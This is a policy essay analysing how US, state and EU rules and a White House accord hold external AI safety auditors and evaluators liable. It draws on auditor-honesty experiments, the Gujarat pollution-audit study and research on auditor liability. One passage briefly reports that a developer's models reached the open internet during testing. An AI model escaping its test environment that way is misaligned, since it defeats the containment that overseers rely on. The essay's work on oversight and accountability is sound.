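New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned only *knowing* falsehoods, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's and cut the fines by 90%. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

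Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Starting in 2028, an auditor will reach its own conclusions about each large developer, so it will matter in practice who answers for a bad audit.

### The federal standard for developers

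The FRONTIER Act would ban a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, in the report it publishes with a new model. Unlike SB 53, this rule doesn't cover interviews or marketing, and it excuses careless mistakes. Anthropic, for example, learned only from a retrospective review that its models had reached the open internet during tests. If a developer in that position had published an assurance about its test environments, California could ask whether it should have checked first, while the federal government would have to show that the developer knew the assurance was false.

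The bill keeps SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the exception has little effect because a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can rarely claim to have made it in good faith.

Larkfield would still risk a fine for the sentence about Oster. A model report must cover the extent to which the developer used a third party, and a false impression on that subject is enough. Larkfield's staff knew about the two days. The fine could also be much larger than in California, because each day a violation continues counts as another violation. If Larkfield left its system card uncorrected for 180 days, the maximum might be $180 million. Larkfield would presumably argue that the bill bans *making* a false statement, which it did once, on the day of publication.

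### The annual audit

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside review. One is a compliance audit, which large developers would need every year. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework. It would describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, explain its methods and disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It would also have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

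The lead auditor has to sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit." A named person is therefore responsible for the conclusion, which partly addresses Coffee's worry that the people who sign have different incentives from their firms. But the bill sets no penalty for a false signature and doesn't specifically ban false statements by these auditors. An injured party would have to rely on ordinary fraud or negligence law, where Cardozo's concern about indeterminate liability still makes it hard for strangers to sue an auditor.

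Two rules protect the auditor's independence. A developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, and whether or how much the developer pays may not depend on the audit's results. The first rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns the developer's shares. The bill does not define "financial interest," so it is less clear whether a large consulting contract counts as one.

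Under the second rule, a developer can't offer an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year after a critical one. Auditors are usually captured this way, since one that hopes to keep a client for ten years has much the same reason to be lenient as one that expects a bonus.

A clean audit report also doesn't mean that the developer's framework is strong, because a developer could comply perfectly with a weak one.

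### IVO assessments

The IVO assessment applies only to "very large" developers, which had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. An IVO would have to decide whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO's conclusion would be an opinion about several uncertain quantities, and critics would find it very hard to prove false.

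The factual requirements are stronger. An IVO would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not suppress an unwelcome draft. The report would have to describe the IVO's methods, the materials it reviewed and any material limit on its access. If Oster had been an IVO, it would have had to include the limits it described in its private memo. The developer would also have to publish a copy, though it could redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material.

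The IVO's lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. This certification is much more specific than the compliance auditor's.

An IVO would also have continuing duties to report. It would have seven days to file a supplemental report if it concludes that its earlier favorable finding no longer holds, or that something the developer told the government has become inaccurate or misleading. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. These duties resemble the reporting role that Gadinis and Mangels proposed for gatekeepers who cannot block misconduct themselves.

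The developer hires both the IVO and the compliance auditor, but for IVOs the bill leaves most of the detail on conflicts of interest to later regulations. It explicitly bans result-based pay for compliance auditors but not for IVOs, which seems a strange omission.

### Would an IVO pay for a false report?

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act bans an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in any report or opinion, but the bill imposes no fine on an IVO that does so. The section's penalty clause covers only "a very large frontier developer" that breaks certain listed subsections or misrepresents something in its reply to an assessment. The subsection banning IVO misrepresentations is not on that list. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, likewise describes the fine as a penalty for "developer violations."

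The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section." This power arguably covers an IVO, though it appears under the heading "Developer violations." Even if it does, an order to stop lying would do little to penalize the IVO for lies it had already told.

(The list of subsections seems to contain a mistake. It includes the one that lets state attorneys general receive reports, which gives developers nothing to violate, and leaves out the next one, on keeping records. As drafted, a developer that destroyed its assessment records would not face this fine.)

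Developers get less leniency when they respond to an assessment. After each one, the developer must report to the government on the findings and on the IVO's opinion of its planned fixes. The developer can be punished for a material misrepresentation or omission in this report. The provision does not mention knowledge, and the good-faith exception for model reports does not apply. On its face, this is close to strict liability, though a court might read some element of fault into the word "misrepresentation." The IVO, by contrast, is subject to a ban that carries no fine.

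An IVO can lose its license. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke the license if the IVO failed to meet its obligations under section 5, which include telling the truth. It would also have to revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards, whether or not the IVO had been careless. The IVO could avoid this only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not make them.

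This could deter an IVO more than damages would. In the earlier example, Oster gained $2 million by signing a false statement, and would sign if the chance of exposure was below about 13%. Suppose instead that Oster would owe no damages if exposed but would lose a license worth $30 million in future business. It would then refuse to sign if the chance of exposure was above about 7%. A license could easily be worth that much because the rule makes developers hire IVOs.

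The threat is credible only if the government is willing to carry it out. If there are three competent IVOs and every very large developer needs one, officials will be reluctant to close any of them. They may decide that a false report was an honest error, or that the safeguards were acceptable after all. The bill does require an annual report to Congress on the IVO market, including the number of IVOs and whether they can meet demand.

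Under general criminal law, knowingly and willfully lying to a federal agency about a material fact is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors could charge an IVO partner who lied this way in a report to the Department of Commerce, but they would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Immunity after a catastrophe

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, is known for a clause that shields IVOs from liability. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the FRONTIER Act as drawn from this broader draft. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same clause, but its sponsors' summary does not mention it.

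Under both versions, an IVO is immune from all claims for loss that arise from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed, if it had a license at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. Victims must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also cannot get the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request.

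The definition of willful misconduct comes from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. It requires an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, without legal or factual justification, in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Negligence and recklessness are not enough. The June drafters copied that law so closely that their text required victims to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person. The July bill drops that paragraph and its requirement for detailed allegations at the start of a case.

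Oddly, the immunity could protect an IVO from negligence claims after a large disaster but not after a smaller one. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose an IVO carelessly approves weak safeguards and an attack seriously injures 40 people. The victims can argue that no catastrophic risk materialized and that they can therefore sue for negligence as usual. If the attack seriously injures 4,000 people, the IVO is immune unless they prove willful misconduct. The IVO would probably dispute the victims' argument in the first case, since the immunity also covers losses "relating to" a catastrophic risk, but its immunity in the second case is clear.

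Property damage is another gap. If an AI-driven cyberattack destroys $2 billion of property without seriously hurting anyone, the owners have no claim against the IVO, even if it lied. Investors and customers who lose money when a false report comes to light, without any disaster, could still sue under ordinary securities and consumer-protection law. IVOs would thus have the most protection from lawsuits in the cases the system is meant to prevent.

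Some limit on liability is sensible. Any likely IVO would be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe, and the threat of bankruptcy might deter careful organizations from becoming IVOs. The drafters chose near-total immunity, but a cap would address this while still exposing the IVO to some financial loss.

The two versions differ more on licenses. Under the June draft, an IVO would lose its license if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, even if it had warned about the problem. The July bill makes an exception for IVOs that gave adequate warnings. This is fairer, but it also gives them a reason to recommend every fix they can think of, because they might lose their license over one they leave out. The June draft's IVO rules would have expired after three years, whereas the July bill sets no end date.

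### State law under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, says this would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Office of Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, though the word "new" might suggest that existing laws survive. For model reports, the Act would in effect replace California's reasonableness standard with a knowledge requirement.

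States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so cases like California's unfair-competition suit against OpenAI could probably continue. The clause also protects only developers from new state obligations, so a state could argue that it can still regulate the auditors, as long as it does not contradict the federal immunity.

A California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state, given the public a way to report their misconduct, and restricted their conflicts of interest. Another California bill, SB 813, originally offered certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act does roughly the reverse, protecting the certifier but not the developer.

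Accounts of what became of the two bills conflict. SB 813 stalled in a Senate committee in 2025, while AB 1405 passed the Assembly that year but not the Senate. Some of the confusion probably comes from California's two-year sessions, in which a bill that stalls in the first year can return in the second. That session has now ended, so each bill has lapsed unless it was enacted. Trahan's office included neither among the state laws it named in July 2026, which suggests that neither had become law by then. This is weak evidence of their final fate, because the office gave only examples and the governor could sign bills until the end of September.

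Connecticut's pilot program for IVOs can help show whether competent IVOs exist and what they cost, but it will reveal little about liability unless only some participants face it.

### Europe's insured certifiers

Under the European Union's AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need approval from a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to check products against EU rules. Article 31(9) requires a notified body to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself.

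The insurance makes it more likely that someone with a valid claim will get paid, such as the company that hired the notified body or a person whom the product injured. It also protects the notified body from bankruptcy. But the AI Act sets no minimum amount of cover, and Article 31(9) doesn't give anyone a right to sue. In a 2017 case about defective breast implants, the EU's highest court left it to national law to decide when a notified body owes damages to patients, and the answer may well vary by country for AI too.

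Unlike the American measures, the AI Act allows fines against the certifier. A notified body that breaches its main obligations, including the duty to verify systems properly, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the maximum for most companies, and the lower figure is the maximum for small ones.

These rules would not have helped with Larkfield's system card. Notified bodies check certain high-risk systems, such as some for biometric identification. The largest general-purpose models fall under separate rules, which the European Commission enforces and which do not require a notified body's approval.

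### The White House accord

The first deadline for the largest American developers to hire an outside auditor comes from a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

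The accord originally had no dates. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to hold" a board committee meeting to review compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract and receive no findings for a year. The findings go to the board committee, and the four commitments don't include publishing them.

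The accord does not make these promises enforceable. It creates no regulatory requirements and imposes no fine on a company that misses a deadline or an auditor that does a poor job. Trump called it morally binding, and Semafor calls it "nonbinding" in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

A company that lies about keeping its promises could still violate other laws. If it falsely announced that an independent auditor was checking its safeguards against biological weapons, it would violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. General consumer-protection law might also apply. If a large developer wrote the audit commitment into its frontier AI framework, California could fine it for not hiring the auditor, though a developer can avoid this risk by leaving the commitment out.

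## Controlled experiments on auditors' honesty

Under both the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, the developer hires its own auditor. The best experimental evidence on that arrangement comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Other researchers have studied auditors' legal liability directly, but mostly in laboratory games with small stakes.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

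Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid a certified private firm, which had to visit three times a year, sample the plant's air and water emissions, and report the results to the plant and the state regulator. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, and people in the industry said a report could cost as little as $200. Doing the work properly cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common type, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

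The old rules already let the regulator punish inaccurate reports severely, by decertifying the auditor and voiding its reports on other plants. But the regulator considered the audits useless and barely reviewed them, so a dishonest auditor had little to fear.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years, in collaboration with the regulator. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

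1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but got no notice of these back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

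Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Their readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges' readings. For one common measure of water pollution, that gap is about twice the legal limit.

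The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and closed about 70% of the gap between reported and true pollution. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The improvement does not seem to come from attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports with its own reports under the other system, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. (The estimated effect on the gap with the back-checks is smaller in this comparison, and not statistically significant.)

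Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

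The experiment changed selection, pay and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It did not change auditors' legal liability, and auditors under both systems faced the same threat of decertification. In the earlier formula, the new system lowered G, the gain from signing a false report, because a plant could no longer fire its auditor for an honest report. It also raised p, the chance of exposure, because someone repeated the readings. The threat of decertification presumably deterred auditors more once someone was checking their work. This suggests that the FRONTIER Act's plan to revoke the licenses of dishonest IVOs may not deter them much unless someone regularly checks their work.

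Of everything in the experiment, the second-year bonus most resembled strict liability, though on a small scale. An inaccurate auditor could lose $350 per audit however careful it had been. Pollution readings in the new system's audits jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends when the bonus began. The researchers did not randomize the bonus, so something else might have changed at the same time, but the jump suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helps even when the client no longer chooses them.

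### Liability in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can change a liability rule while holding everything else fixed. *The Methodology of Laboratory Markets and Its Implications for Agency Research* (1985) describes markets run under negligence and strict liability, and *Negligence Versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (Dopuch and King, 1990) compares the two rules for auditors.

King and Schwartz (2000), in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, combined each of these rules with two ways of calculating damages. Out-of-pocket damages repay what the investor lost, so the auditor owes more when the investor has invested more. Independent damages are a sum that does not depend on the investment. An investor who will recover every loss has little reason to be cautious, so the model that King and Schwartz were testing favors strict liability with independent damages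 (Yu 2006, *Credibility of Financial Reporting and Auditor Independence Under Alternative Legal Systems*).

Players' choices mostly moved in the directions the model predicted, but differed from its exact figures. Under strict liability with out-of-pocket damages, those playing auditors were the best at predicting how much investors would invest but the least likely to choose the most profitable response, so something other than money was probably influencing them.

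Zhang, Church and Ackert (1998), in *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior*, asked whether people can work out what liability will cost them. They ran 12 sessions, each with six business and economics students. In every round, the students bid to inspect an investment that had a 50% chance of losing $10, and computerized buyers hired the five lowest bidders. A careless inspection cost the student $0.50 and missed 60% of the bad investments, while a careful one missed 40%. A student who missed a bad investment was liable 90% of the time after a careless inspection and 40% after a careful one.

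When each side paid its own legal costs, the expected litigation cost was $2.07 for a careless inspection and $0.78 for a careful one, so care was worth taking if it cost less than an extra $1.29. Students were careful more often when care cost less, but they responded to its cost far less precisely than the theory assumes. They should always have been careful in sessions where care cost an extra $1, and never where it cost an extra $2 or $3. In fact, they were careful only slightly more than half the time at $1 and a little under a third of the time at $2 or $3.

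The small stakes may explain some of this imprecision. When care cost an extra $1, being careless lost a student only about 29 cents per round on average, and students earned about $18 for 100 minutes. They also didn't have to cover any overall losses, which made them judgment-proof on a small scale. The experiment had no group without liability, so it can't show how much liability itself increased care. Still, the students knew every probability, while Oster would have to guess the chance that its biological tests had missed something, that anyone would sue, and that a court would blame it.

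Very large, rare penalties may deter less than smaller, more predictable ones. *How Auditor Legal Liability Influences the Detection and Frequency of Fraudulent Financial Reporting* summarizes experiments by Burton and colleagues (2011) that compared two penalty systems with the same average penalty for missing a fraud. Under the system without extreme penalties, auditors worked harder to find fraud and the people they audited committed less of it. This result gives some support to a cap like Coffee's. But capping the largest awards would also lower the average penalty, so a legislature would have to make smaller penalties larger or more frequent to keep the average the same, as in the experiments.

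A negligence standard may also protect careful gatekeepers less than it seems to. *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations* (Kadous, 2000) found that the consequences of an audit failure can affect the standard of care jurors apply. If an attack followed Oster's approval, a jury might decide that even three months of testing was too little.

*The economics of credence goods* (2011) found a clearer benefit from liability. It studies markets where an expert seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Standard theory predicts that such a market works well if sellers are liable or if customers can verify what they received. In the experiment, liability had a crucial effect, while verifiability had at most a minor one. However, these sellers were liable for their own services, so they are more like Larkfield than Oster.

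### Who hires the auditor

Laboratory evidence on auditor selection is consistent with the findings from Gujarat. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested the effect of selection directly, which the Gujarat researchers did not. They gave managers the power to hire and fire auditors in some experimental markets and gave it to investors in others. Auditors were significantly less likely to violate their independence when investors had that power, and further analysis suggested that fewer violations increased the total gains in these markets.

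*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment with 81 auditors in China that varied both who chose the auditor and the risk of a lawsuit. Independence improved when the regulator chose the auditor. The participants were professionals, but they were answering a survey and had no client to lose. Statistical studies of audit fees use data on real clients but can't assign them at random.

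### Biased but sincere

A Gujarat auditor who wrote down a reading without taking a sample knew it was false. AI risk evaluators may more often believe what they sign, even when their relationship with the developer has influenced their judgment.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors' answers had no real consequences. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias."

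In a second experiment, 112 paid volunteers played the buyer of a company, its seller, or an agent advising one of them. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters their most impartial estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by an expert panel. Sellers' agents gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

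Some agents had a fixed fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates. In a third experiment with 112 more volunteers, every agent had a fixed fee, but the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million. A flat fee like Gujarat's may therefore not be enough when the claim is a judgment and the evaluator feels it is working for the developer.

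A penalty for knowing falsehood doesn't cover this kind of error. Suppose Oster's lead tester has worked alongside Larkfield for a year and sincerely believes two days of testing were enough. She would not violate the FRONTIER Act's ban on knowing misrepresentations by IVOs, and she would violate a scienter rule only if a court found her belief reckless. She could still be liable under a negligence or strict liability rule.

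Neither rule would make her aware of the bias. Moore and colleagues argue that legal penalties are too remote to counter influences that are immediate, certain and unnoticed. But a $3 bonus is a weak test of that claim, and it provides little evidence of how an evaluator would behave if a mistake could put it out of business. Liability can also change what the firm does. If Oster feared paying damages, it could have someone with no ties to Larkfield review her conclusion. In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, King (2000) found that auditors showed self-serving bias, but that belonging to a group could neutralize it. Strong professional norms within a firm might have a similar effect.

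Moore and colleagues asked half of the professional auditors for their own valuation first, and found that this made no significant difference. The procedure is close to a possible remedy for evaluators, which is to make them write down their own estimate before they see the developer's.

### Which AI claims could a second tester re-measure?

The back-checks in Gujarat were possible because pollution is a physical quantity that a second team can measure with the same equipment. A second team could check some AI safety claims in a similar way.

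| Claim | What a second tester could do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored Y on test X | Rerun the test on the same version, with the same tools and grading | Whether the test measures the danger |
| The model is below a danger threshold | Test it without safeguards and try harder to bring out the ability | An ability that neither tester managed to bring out |
| The safeguards block misuse | Attack the released product | Attacks that someone invents later |
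| The developer followed its framework | Check a sample of logs and records | Anything nobody recorded |
| Catastrophic risk is "very low" | Give a second opinion | Whether either opinion is right |

Test scores are the easiest to check. In one respect they are easier to check than pollution, because Larkfield can save the exact version of its model and let another laboratory test it a year later, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. Rerunning BenchCAD with the grading Anthropic had described could have revealed the error in the company's system card. But scores vary between runs, so a small difference proves little. The researchers in Gujarat could average out such noise over many readings, but they would have much less data to average for an evaluator that sees three models a year.

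Retesting can disprove a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability more reliably than it can confirm the claim. If a second tester gets Larkfield-3 to do what Larkfield said it couldn't, the claim is false, but if the second tester fails too, the model may be safe or both testers may have used poor methods. Someone must also judge whether a given score crosses a threshold such as the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

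Back-checks should also be unannounced where possible. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their ordinary audits and could run their cleaning equipment on those days. A developer could similarly give its evaluator a better-behaved version of its product, so a second tester should sometimes test the version customers use. Even that would not have uncovered the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which customers never saw, though a records check might have if the logs had been on.

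Other features of the Gujarat setting would be harder to copy for AI. The researchers had dozens of certified audit firms to assign, while only a few evaluators can run the most difficult AI tests. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool would copy only part of the treatment. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to submit audits, and the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Even so, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year.

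Overall risk verdicts are the least suitable for back-checks. A developer might rate a risk "very low" and a panel of independent experts might rate it "low," just as the experts in the valuation experiment disagreed with the agents. Readers would find the disagreement useful, but a regulator could hardly cut the first evaluator's pay over it without knowing who was right.

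## What happened when auditors' and raters' liability changed

A careless auditor in the laboratory games lost a few dollars at most, but real auditors can lose their firms. Legislatures and courts have changed how much auditors stand to lose several times, and researchers have used these changes to test whether gatekeepers behave differently when they have more to lose. Auditors and credit raters with more to lose tend to give more warnings, but there is much less evidence that their warnings are more accurate.

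### American auditors after 1995

Several of these studies count going-concern warnings, which an American auditor must include in its report when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Companies dislike these warnings, partly because they can scare off lenders and help cause the failure they predict. Much like Oster deciding whether to endorse "below the threshold," the auditor has to make an uncertain judgment for a client that badly wants a particular answer.

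The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made class actions against auditors harder to win. It also generally limited an auditor's liability to its own share of the damages. Previously, an auditor could also have to pay the shares of defendants who had no money. The limit matters most when the client is bankrupt, because the auditor is then often the richest defendant left.

Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, examined the last audit reports of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. Auditors were less likely to have warned about these companies after the Reform Act than before it, after adjusting for financial stress, company size, defaults and the timing of the report and the filing. This decline came even though the act also wrote auditors' duty to assess a company's survival into federal law.

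According to *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001), the decline in warnings came among bankrupt companies that had shown little financial stress, because auditors had more leeway in those cases. An auditor will probably warn about a company that is plainly collapsing whatever the law on damages, so liability should matter most in close calls, which include AI models just under a danger threshold.

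Two follow-up studies found similar results. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2006), in *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments*, studied 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001 and found that warnings fell most sharply at the six largest audit firms. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment*, studied 1,871 troubled companies rather than only bankrupt ones. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and less likely still in 1999–2000. The second drop is harder to attribute to a law passed in 1995. Auditors may have been slow to learn how much their legal risk had fallen, or the stock-market boom may have made everyone less careful, as Coffee thought.

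The main weakness of this research is that it has no comparison group. The act covered all auditors of public companies at once, so anything else that changed in the mid-1990s could explain the results. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, note that all the major American audit firms also became limited liability partnerships around the same time, which protected their partners' personal wealth. Either change, or both, could have caused the sharp drop at the biggest firms.

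### More warnings or better warnings

Even if the 1995 act caused the decline, auditors did not necessarily become less honest. They may have given too many warnings before the act to protect themselves. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to count both the failures auditors missed and the false alarms they raised.

Suppose auditors review 1,000 troubled companies, of which 100 will fail within a year. The table shows two ways the auditors might respond to higher liability.

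| | Warnings | Failures with a warning | False alarms | Share of warnings that prove right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| After, with more defensive caution | 350 | 75 | 275 | 21% |
| After, with better checking | 200 | 75 | 125 | 38% |

A researcher who studies only bankrupt companies sees the same improvement in both cases, from 60 warnings to 75. If the researcher instead counts warnings among all troubled companies, they rise sharply in the first case but not in the second, which might suggest that better checking had achieved nothing. Only the last two columns distinguish the two responses. Investors' reactions can also help tell them apart, since a warning that is right 38% of the time should move prices more than one that is right 21% of the time.

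Defensive caution can be an improvement. If missing one failure does as much damage as 20 false alarms, the cautious auditors in the table do better than the old ones, because they catch 15 more failures while raising only 135 more false alarms. Missing a biological weapons risk could easily do more damage than 20 false alarms. But the auditors have not learned anything new about which companies will fail.

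### Differences between American states

In some U.S. states, a lender or investor who relied on a careless audit can sue the auditor for negligence, while in others third parties mostly can't. States also divide damages among defendants differently. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to give going-concern warnings to distressed clients from high-liability states than to those from low-liability states.

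That comparison is not very convincing alone, because companies in New Jersey may differ from companies in Texas in ways the data don't capture. Anantharaman and colleagues therefore also studied two sharp cuts in auditors' liability to third parties, in California in 1992 and in New Jersey in 1995. Warnings to companies in those states became significantly less common relative to warnings elsewhere. This is better evidence than the studies of the federal act, because the economy and the federal reform also affected the comparison companies and so can't easily explain the difference. Auditors probably do warn less when they have less to fear from lawsuits, but the result doesn't show how many of the lost warnings would have been false alarms.

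An insurer must estimate how much it will eventually pay on claims and set that money aside, and an auditor can push it to set aside more. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini (2012) used 3,107 of these estimates from 1993 to 2004 to test whether auditors demand more caution in states with stricter liability. They included only private insurers operating in one state, to keep federal securities law from affecting the comparison, and reported the first evidence that state liability standards affect auditors' behavior. Again, a more cautious estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

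The most awkward result for supporters of gatekeeper liability comes from research on the audit interference rule, which limits an auditor's ability to defend itself by blaming the client's negligence. When a state rejects the rule, more of the legal risk falls on the client. Temple University's *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* summarizes research by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues on changes in the rule between 2000 and 2015. After a state rejected it, clients paid higher audit fees and were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. Clients probably take more care when they have more at risk, according to another Temple summary. This suggests that an AI law shouldn't let Larkfield shift the blame to Oster, since Larkfield controls both the evidence and the testing budget.

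Corrected accounts are a tricky measure because a company corrects its accounts only after somebody finds an error. Fewer corrections could mean fewer errors or fewer discoveries. If liability made auditors look harder, corrections might even rise at first. Undiscovered fraud counts as good accounting in this data. Studies of bankruptcy avoid part of this problem, because a public company can't go bankrupt in secret. False safety claims are more like hidden fraud, since a dangerous model that nobody misuses may look just like a safe one.

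### Audits before a sale of shares

American auditors face unusually high liability when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors who sue over a false statement in the offering documents don't have to prove scienter, so the auditor must rely on its due-diligence defense. Investors who sue under federal law over an ordinary annual report usually do have to prove it. The company's auditor therefore faces a more lenient standard within a year or two of the offering.

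*Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg, 2008) compared companies' accruals from before and after the offering. Accruals are the part of reported profit that is not yet cash, such as sales customers haven't paid for. Managers can inflate profit by being optimistic about them. The audited accruals from before the offering were negative on average, and lower than those from after it.

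Managers have most to gain from a high share price at the time of the sale, so if they were free to make the accounts look better, one would expect the opposite result. The finding fits the theory that auditors are stricter when they face more liability. But the stricter rules also apply to the company, its directors and its underwriters, so any of them might have insisted on cautious accounts. Companies also change after going public, because they have new money to spend. And negative accruals indicate low reported profits, which may not be accurate.

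*Litigation Risk and Abnormal Accruals* (2010), a working paper with data from 1989 to 2007, jointly estimates how litigation risk and accruals affect each other. Clients that posed a higher risk of litigation against their auditors reported less aggressive accruals, other things equal, but aggressive accruals also made lawsuits more likely. A simple comparison of litigation risk and accruals would mix the two effects and might hide the first.

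### British firms that gained limited liability

In 2001, Britain began allowing audit firms to become limited liability partnerships (LLPs). Lennox and Li cite figures from the accountants' professional body showing that open claims against the six largest firms had risen from three in 1983 to 627 in 1993.

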